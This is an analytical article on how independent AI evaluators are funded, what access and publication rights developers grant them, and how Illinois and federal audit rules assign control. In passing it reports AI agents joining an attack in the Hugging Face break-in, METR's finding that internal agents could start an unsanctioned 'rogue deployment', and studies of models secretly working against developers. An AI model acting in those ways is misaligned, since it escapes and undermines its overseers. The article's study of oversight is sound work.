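Epoch depends more on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, than on any of these clients. Coefficient Giving has donated about $47.8 million to Epoch since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is about 96% of the money in Epoch's published donation list, which leaves out small gifts and one grant of undisclosed size. Epoch could probably survive losing OpenAI's business, but it would have to shrink drastically without Coefficient Giving.

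Such funding can be very uneven. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The drop may look worse than it is, because charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Still, an organisation with such irregular income has to think constantly about what its next large donor wants.

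Some of these donors also have ties to the companies whose models are being tested. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to funding for METR.

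An evaluator might go easy on Anthropic to please people who own part of the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant. It also describes SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices and whose main funder is Tallinn. SaferAI has ranked Anthropic first but has repeatedly lowered its score, which one would not expect from an evaluator trying to please Anthropic's owners. The scores alone can't show whether the top ranking reflects favouritism or better practices.

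Philanthropic money could also push evaluators toward alarming results. Many of these donors give because they think AI could be catastrophic, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing to worry about might seem a poor use of their money. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and fears AI has reasons to welcome both reassuring and alarming results. Having several donors with different outlooks protects an evaluator's independence better than trying to find one donor with no opinions.

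METR and AVERI, the audit institute that Miles Brundage founded, both rely on a range of donors but have different rules on gifts from AI developers' employees. Barnes explained that METR used to be open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. AVERI accepts money from former employees and from current employees who are not executives. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage named most of its other donors and said that none provides a majority of its funding. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reported that AVERI took no payment for a pilot audit of Google DeepMind, though AVERI does accept free use of developers' models.

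METR's rule is safer because a developer's employees usually own shares in the company, but the rule also turns away people who may be giving because of what they have seen at work. The difference will matter more as employees turn those shares into charitable gifts. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders said they would give away 80% of their wealth. They named no recipients, but if some of the money reaches evaluators through a large foundation, rules about individual donors may not cover it.

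Evaluators can also own shares. Elizabeth Barnes pledged most of an OpenAI holding to charity, but Epoch deliberately invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies. It argues that the gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. The investments are part of a diversified portfolio, so one unfavourable test result would hardly affect them, but they give Epoch a small stake in the industry's overall success.

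### Access, jobs and informal ties

According to NPR, METR wrote in a report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the developers employ thousands of people.

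Evaluators also have some bargaining power. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI needed an account of the incident that the public would believe, and it could not write one alone. An evaluator with a reputation for independence is most useful to a company in trouble, so it can ask for better terms then than before an ordinary release, though this advantage shrinks as the scandal fades.

Individual evaluators can also depend on developers for future jobs. Hashim estimated that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in fields such as philosophy or economics. People who want to understand frontier models may find the access even more attractive than the pay. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, was an adviser to AVERI when it launched in January 2026, and by late June had announced a move to OpenAI as head of strategic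 futures. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Ball's advice. But evaluators see colleagues make such moves, and anyone who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid angering it, whoever pays for the evaluation.

Barnes answers that METR has to compete with developers for staff, because evaluators who don't follow the latest research can't judge increasingly complex safety arguments. METR's new donations may let it pay higher salaries, which would help it keep staff but also increase the amount it must raise from donors every year.

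Evaluators also depend on developers' employees, whose help they often need to know which documents to ask for. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Even if OpenAI is right about the firings, staff who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

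## What AI evaluators are allowed to see and publish

METR took no fee for its first tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but it had no right to share its findings outside the two companies. Evaluators have since won better terms, mostly by negotiating with one developer at a time. These terms can matter as much as money, because a developer that controls what an evaluator sees or publishes has less need to influence its conclusions.

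### Tests under secrecy agreements

METR was part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, when it tested GPT-4. METR later said that nondisclosure agreements covered all of this early work and that nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the version it later released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. The testers also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), which might have revealed abilities they missed. OpenAI acknowledged both gaps when it released GPT-4 and wrote that a reliable judgement would need further experiments.

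METR asked people not to call its work on GPT-4 an audit. The work was close to a formality as a check on the model's release, but METR valued it as a trial run for later evaluations.

By 2025 METR could publish its own report on GPT-5, with some material removed. When a reader asked what had been removed, Lucas Sato of METR listed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given the company. Sato said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Readers could not check this, but they knew what kind of information was missing.

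### How limited access weakens a conclusion

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply an evaluator can probe the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. "White-box" access lets the evaluator examine and alter those workings freely.

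One proposal combines evaluators' access to a model and the information they receive into three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. The proposal reserves the highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a large jump in abilities or a release that depends on the evaluation's results. In practice, evaluators have often had little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

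Poor access mainly makes an evaluator more likely to miss a danger. No one can try every question that users might ask, so black-box results depend heavily on which questions the evaluator thinks to ask. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new tests or rerun failed ones.

Suppose that 20% of models have some dangerous ability, and that evaluators never report it in a model that lacks it. If full access lets an evaluator detect the ability 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has it to about 2%. If limited access cuts the detection rate to 40%, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 13%. Limited access weakens a positive finding much less, because a model that breaks into a practice computer during a two-day test can do so regardless of what else the evaluator saw. Fuller access also reduces false alarms, as Charnock and colleagues note,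 but a limited evaluation is generally a better reason to delay a release than to approve one.

Extensive access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who has read everything about a model's training data may still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, without access to the model's internal workings. Deeper access also takes longer to use. The access levels don't cover publication, so an evaluator with the highest level could still be unable to publish their findings.

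### One report on four developers

METR had more access and more editorial freedom for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 than in its earlier engagements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required approval.

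METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. None of the companies could have blocked that conclusion, but they could withdraw silently, so a fifth company could have taken part and left without readers knowing. If companies with worse problems are more likely to withdraw, a report based on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is.

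METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, but it decided for itself what was important. Some supporting details were removed without any note in the text. METR also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' safety. That probably made it easier for the companies to take part, but it also spared them the kind of pressure that port inspectors put on classification societies by publishing a score for each one.

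METR could still be blunt about a single company. That same month it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR much wider access five months later. By then, however, Anthropic had publicly promised such access and named METR as an example of who might receive it.

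### Six days at OpenAI

METR's independence was under more pressure when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was already facing public criticism. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, four weeks after their first visit.

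OpenAI initially planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The researchers then gave OpenAI a report questioning how it had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to settle those questions. They noted in a second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the first two days, it would have rested on a narrower set of records that OpenAI had selected.

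METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident, so METR's researchers could describe what the agents had done but not judge how well the company had responded. OpenAI published a separate report that the researchers had not seen in advance.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report had directly quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures. After further feedback from OpenAI, the researchers corrected the report and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

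The researchers stood by their substantive conclusions and said that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions. The published report found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so it was not a whitewash. But the researchers admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this had influenced how they drafted and edited the report and handled redactions. Outsiders can't compare the drafts to see how much difference it made.

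Some of the report's weaknesses came from how the researchers did the analysis, not from OpenAI's edits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and delegated much of the work to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

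According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood accepted tighter publication limits when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and not to disclose redactions independently.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the developer trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its competitors followed, and said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that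 OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence", but that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

Later that month, President Trump and AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes the pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could keep the pledge while giving evaluators much less than employee-like access.

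Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that Amodei's promise, even if fully kept, would achieve little if METR were the evaluator. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also thought that METR was too small and had no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke.

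The last of these objections is hard to answer. Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but they have legal authority, and a bank can't send them away because it dislikes their report. The objection about social ties is weaker, because METR disclosed the ties and they had not stopped it from rejecting Anthropic's reasoning in May. The ties could still affect smaller judgements that no one outside would notice.

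### Negotiations over who may edit

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and chose what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

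These replies leave room for considerable control. A new evaluator at Anthropic would need approval when it had the most reason to make a good impression. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company that defines "confidential" broadly could use that clause to remove much of a report without claiming a right to approve it.

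METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would let an employee describe a problem without a manager knowing who had raised it. METR also proposed that researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to a company's code and computing systems as an employee working on similar questions.

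### Anthropic's three tiers

A day later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun getting access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, including company computers and office space. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish all of its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would examine that information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

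Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These are the strongest known publication terms in any of the recent agreements.

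Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. An evaluator in the first tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second tier, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in it.

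Reuters reported that SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. This gradual approach makes sense for a company sharing secrets with an evaluator it doesn't know well, but it also makes SecureBio's prospects depend partly on how Anthropic receives the review. That raises R in the honesty condition even if no money is at stake. The approval requirement is compatible with SecureBio's own publication rules only if Anthropic uses it solely to protect confidential information.

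METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described a recent report on this subject that raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. This is an early sign that evaluators can publish uncomfortable findings under Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also announced a plan for METR to review two of the company's own incidents. That may be a harder test, because the findings could embarrass Anthropic in particular.

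### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The work focuses on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

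Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report the gap, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing mistaken rumours, but it could also keep true accounts out of the report.

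METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see training records and copies of the model saved at different stages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment but not yet on its scope.

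Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, may follow in early 2027.

Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models, does its work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The newsletter thezvi compared this to contract work, which seems fair. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, so Goodfire's independence matters less than that of the other three.

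The table compares the agreements whose terms are best known.

| | METR, four developers (May 2026) | METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One-month assessment window | Six days over three visits | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended |
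| Access | Best internal models, chains of thought and non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Similar to risk staff; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and results |
| Choice of interviewees | Unspecified | Unspecified | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague | OpenAI approves them; Apollo may request others | OpenAI approves them |
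| Developer's approval | Needed for non-public facts, not for the report | No stated veto; OpenAI gave feedback on the draft | No veto | No veto over unfavourable findings; restrictions on what employees say | No public results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Unspecified |
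| Right to object publicly | METR could flag redactions it considered important | The team could state that important information was missing | METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain the effect of redactions and refusals to confirm | Unspecified |

### Where the terms fall short of the pledges

OpenAI's agreements do not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considered interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

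Internal messages would also show evaluators what staff said before anyone knew an outsider would read it. At Boeing, a note from 2013 showed that staff had decided to describe the MCAS software differently to outsiders. An evaluator that saw only official documents and approved interviewees would probably not have found the note.

Amodei's pledge, which Altman had said OpenAI would follow, included checking whether a company keeps its own safety commitments. thezvi pointed out that none of the four OpenAI assessments does this. They cover models, training and safeguards, and checking whether OpenAI follows its own policies would require something closer to an audit. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator. Some variation is reasonable because the four evaluators are doing different jobs, but it makes it harder for readers to tell what any one of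 them could have found.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Such access is compatible with the criticism. Apollo will see training data and unreleased models that outside evaluators rarely saw a few years ago, and these may be more useful than Slack for its questions. But OpenAI still decides which questions outsiders can investigate, and an evaluator with deep access to one training run can say very little about the others.

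### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to restrict evaluators. Reuters reported that companies worry that evaluators working inside one developer could carry its methods to a rival. A method can be valuable to a rival even if the evaluator only remembers it. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators who review several companies could pass on such knowledge inadvertently. An evaluator with grey-box access may also be able to work out parts of a model's design from its outputs. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack.

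A small nonprofit evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Developers can reduce many of these risks without controlling what the evaluator concludes. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files an evaluator opens, escorts and secure reading rooms. The companies have considered having their employees watch embedded teams at work, which would protect secrets but make private interviews impossible.

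Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would directly address the risk of leaks to rivals, but it would have serious drawbacks. Few organisations can do this work, and an evaluator limited to one developer would depend much more on that developer and find it harder to notice when one company's precautions were weaker than another's.

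Redactions are harder to deal with, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need to see the evidence and reasoning to decide whether they agree with an evaluator's verdict, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. On this view, Apollo's right to keep an unfavourable conclusion is worth much less if OpenAI removes the evidence for it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction helps, but doesn't replace the missing evidence.

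The best existing solution seems to be for the company and the evaluator to agree in advance on narrow categories of information that can be removed, as Anthropic and METR did. The company then has to show that a passage falls into one of these categories before removing it, and can't make up a new trade secret claim after seeing a draft that embarrasses it.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

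Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

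Balesni reported hearing in a final call that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it.

OpenAI stood by its explanation that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It said that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

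On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and external ones. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

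After OpenAI announced its November agreements, all three criticised the terms, which they thought would make it easy for the company to hide things. Altman had already promised evaluators employee-like access, but Balesni recalled seeing them negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these conversations were happening at all.

An approved list, like the one for Apollo, specifies who may talk to an evaluator, but after the dismissals someone on the list could still worry about saying too much. Anthropic's rule for METR is clearer because it names the few subjects staff must avoid and lets them discuss the rest. The rule would protect staff even better if Anthropic also promised not to punish honest mistakes about those limits.

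## What laws and standards require of AI auditors

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI reached with evaluators in 2026 are private contracts, and either company can offer worse terms next time. Legislators can make some of those terms mandatory. Illinois has ordered the largest frontier developers to hire auditors from 2028, a bill in Congress would add federally licensed assessors, and a European code of practice calls for external evaluators. All three let the developer choose the tester.

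### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third US state to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The other two states require developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

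The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

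The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act, the main one being to follow a framework that the developer wrote. It does not have to judge whether any model is safe. The framework includes the thresholds at which the developer would treat a model as dangerous, so a developer can make compliance easier by promising less. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have the authority they need.

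The developer selects and pays the auditor. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but no official has to approve the choice. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the results.

The act does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is unclear whether Accenture's separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools or the free tokens that METR accepts would. The ban applies to the auditing organisation and does not mention its staff. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, so an individual auditor with shares in the developer might only have to disclose them.

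The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. The clause does not mention staff, so an auditor who wanted to interview engineers might depend on the developer's goodwill.

A developer may also restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. These are ordinary precautions with secret material, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on writing contracts for evaluators, warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence. It mentions escrow, in which a neutral party holds the notes, as a possible arrangement.

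The act names nobody to settle a dispute over access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arbitration body whose decisions would bind both sides. It also proposes letting an evaluator conclude that it had too little evidence to decide, so that a developer could not improve its result by withholding information. The Illinois auditor must describe the information it reviewed, which lets it point out gaps, but the act does not specify what happens if the gaps are large.

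### Who sees the report

The Illinois auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy. They can also ask the developer for access to the report, but the act provides that access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by those two offices from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected the offices to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit or with the developer's cooperation. Still, the act gives officials no express right to read the whole report. A regulator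 who suspects a developer has removed too much would have to rely on the developer's own explanation to judge.

The act gives the auditor no express right to publish anything or to report its concerns to the state. Its whistleblower protections apparently cover only the developer's employees. An auditor could report a critical safety incident through the channel the act provides for the public, unless its confidentiality agreement with the developer prevented it.

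The act penalizes only developers. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer violates the act if it departs from its own framework, so an auditor who reports a serious departure gives the attorney general evidence against the auditor's own client. This makes a lenient auditor more valuable to the developer, and an auditor who misses or hides such a departure faces no penalty under the act.

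### What a fixed fee leaves open

Even with the ban on results-based pay, an evaluator can lose future work by writing a harsh report. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, hires Fenwick, the invented evaluator, for the 2028 audit at a fixed fee of $1 million, and both obey the Illinois act. If Fenwick writes mild reports, it has a 90% chance of keeping the job each year. A harsh report in 2028 would cut its chance of being rehired for 2029 to 40%.

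At a discount rate of 10%, being rehired for 2029 is worth about $5 million to Fenwick today, because it would probably lead to several more years of fees. Cutting the chance of being rehired by 50 percentage points therefore costs Fenwick about $2.5 million. Its 2028 fee does not depend on the verdict, but this $2.5 million, two and a half times the fee, does. If a false report has a 5% chance of exposure, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost Fenwick more than $50 million.

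Northgate's duty to publish begins when it receives a report. If Fenwick mentions its likely findings at a meeting in October, Northgate might be able to end the contract before Fenwick finishes writing and hire another firm. The act does not require a developer to announce that it has changed auditors or to explain why. European manufacturers of medical devices, by contrast, must disclose earlier refusals when they apply to a new certifier.

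Northgate could also ask several firms how they would interpret an unclear duty before signing with any of them. It could tell Fenwick that consulting work might be available next year, unless a court decided that this was a financial interest. The ban on results-based pay is still useful because it stops Northgate from offering a bonus for a clean report, but Northgate still controls Fenwick's future work (R in the honesty condition).

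### The bill in Congress

Congress may replace the Illinois audit before it begins. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists Illinois SB 315 among the state laws the bill aims to override. As of October the bill had only been introduced, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

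The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed to assess AI developers. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would issue the licences.

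| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | Developer, without official approval | Developer, without official approval | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | Developer; pay cannot depend on results | Developer; pay cannot depend on results | Presumably the developer; regulators would write the conflict-of-interest rules |
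| Who decides what it may see? | The law, for necessary materials; developer sets security rules | The law, which adds staff and systems; developer sets security rules | The law, as for the audit; security rules must be "narrowly tailored" |
| Who decides what becomes public? | Developer redacts; officials have no express right to the full report | Developer redacts, but sends the full version to the under secretary | Developer redacts; the under secretary can review redactions |
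| What follows a bad or wrong verdict? | Developer can change auditor; no penalty for the auditor | Developer can change auditor; no penalty for the auditor | Developer can change IVO; a lax IVO can lose its licence |

The bill is slightly inconsistent about federal access to the compliance audit. One clause lets federal officials obtain the redacted report on request, while another requires a developer that redacts anything to send the under secretary the full text. The second clause would matter more in practice because it applies without a request.

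An IVO would have a harder job than a compliance auditor, because it would have to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate as well as whether the developer follows them. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could easily disagree about that, and the more widely they disagree, the more developers gain from shopping for a tester. The licence requirement would at least exclude assessors who could not show their independence from the AI industry. Applicants would also have to submit their methods for approval and disclose their funding sources.

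The delivery rule may be the most useful provision. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften the text before officials saw it. If an IVO later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell both. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A similar rule could have brought Tractebel's alleged refusal at Brumadinho to the regulator's attention.

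The bill has no clause on a developer ending its contract with an IVO between reports, so an IVO with serious doubts but no finished conclusion might leave without telling anyone about them. The under secretary could close this gap by regulation, for instance by requiring both sides to explain why a contract ended early.

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, in effect a back-check. The bill allows the order to go either to the developer, which would then obtain the assessment, or to a licensed IVO. Ordering an IVO directly seems to let the government choose the checker. That would be a much stronger check, because an assessor hired by the developer has the same reasons to be lenient as the first one.

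### Losing a licence without facing a lawsuit

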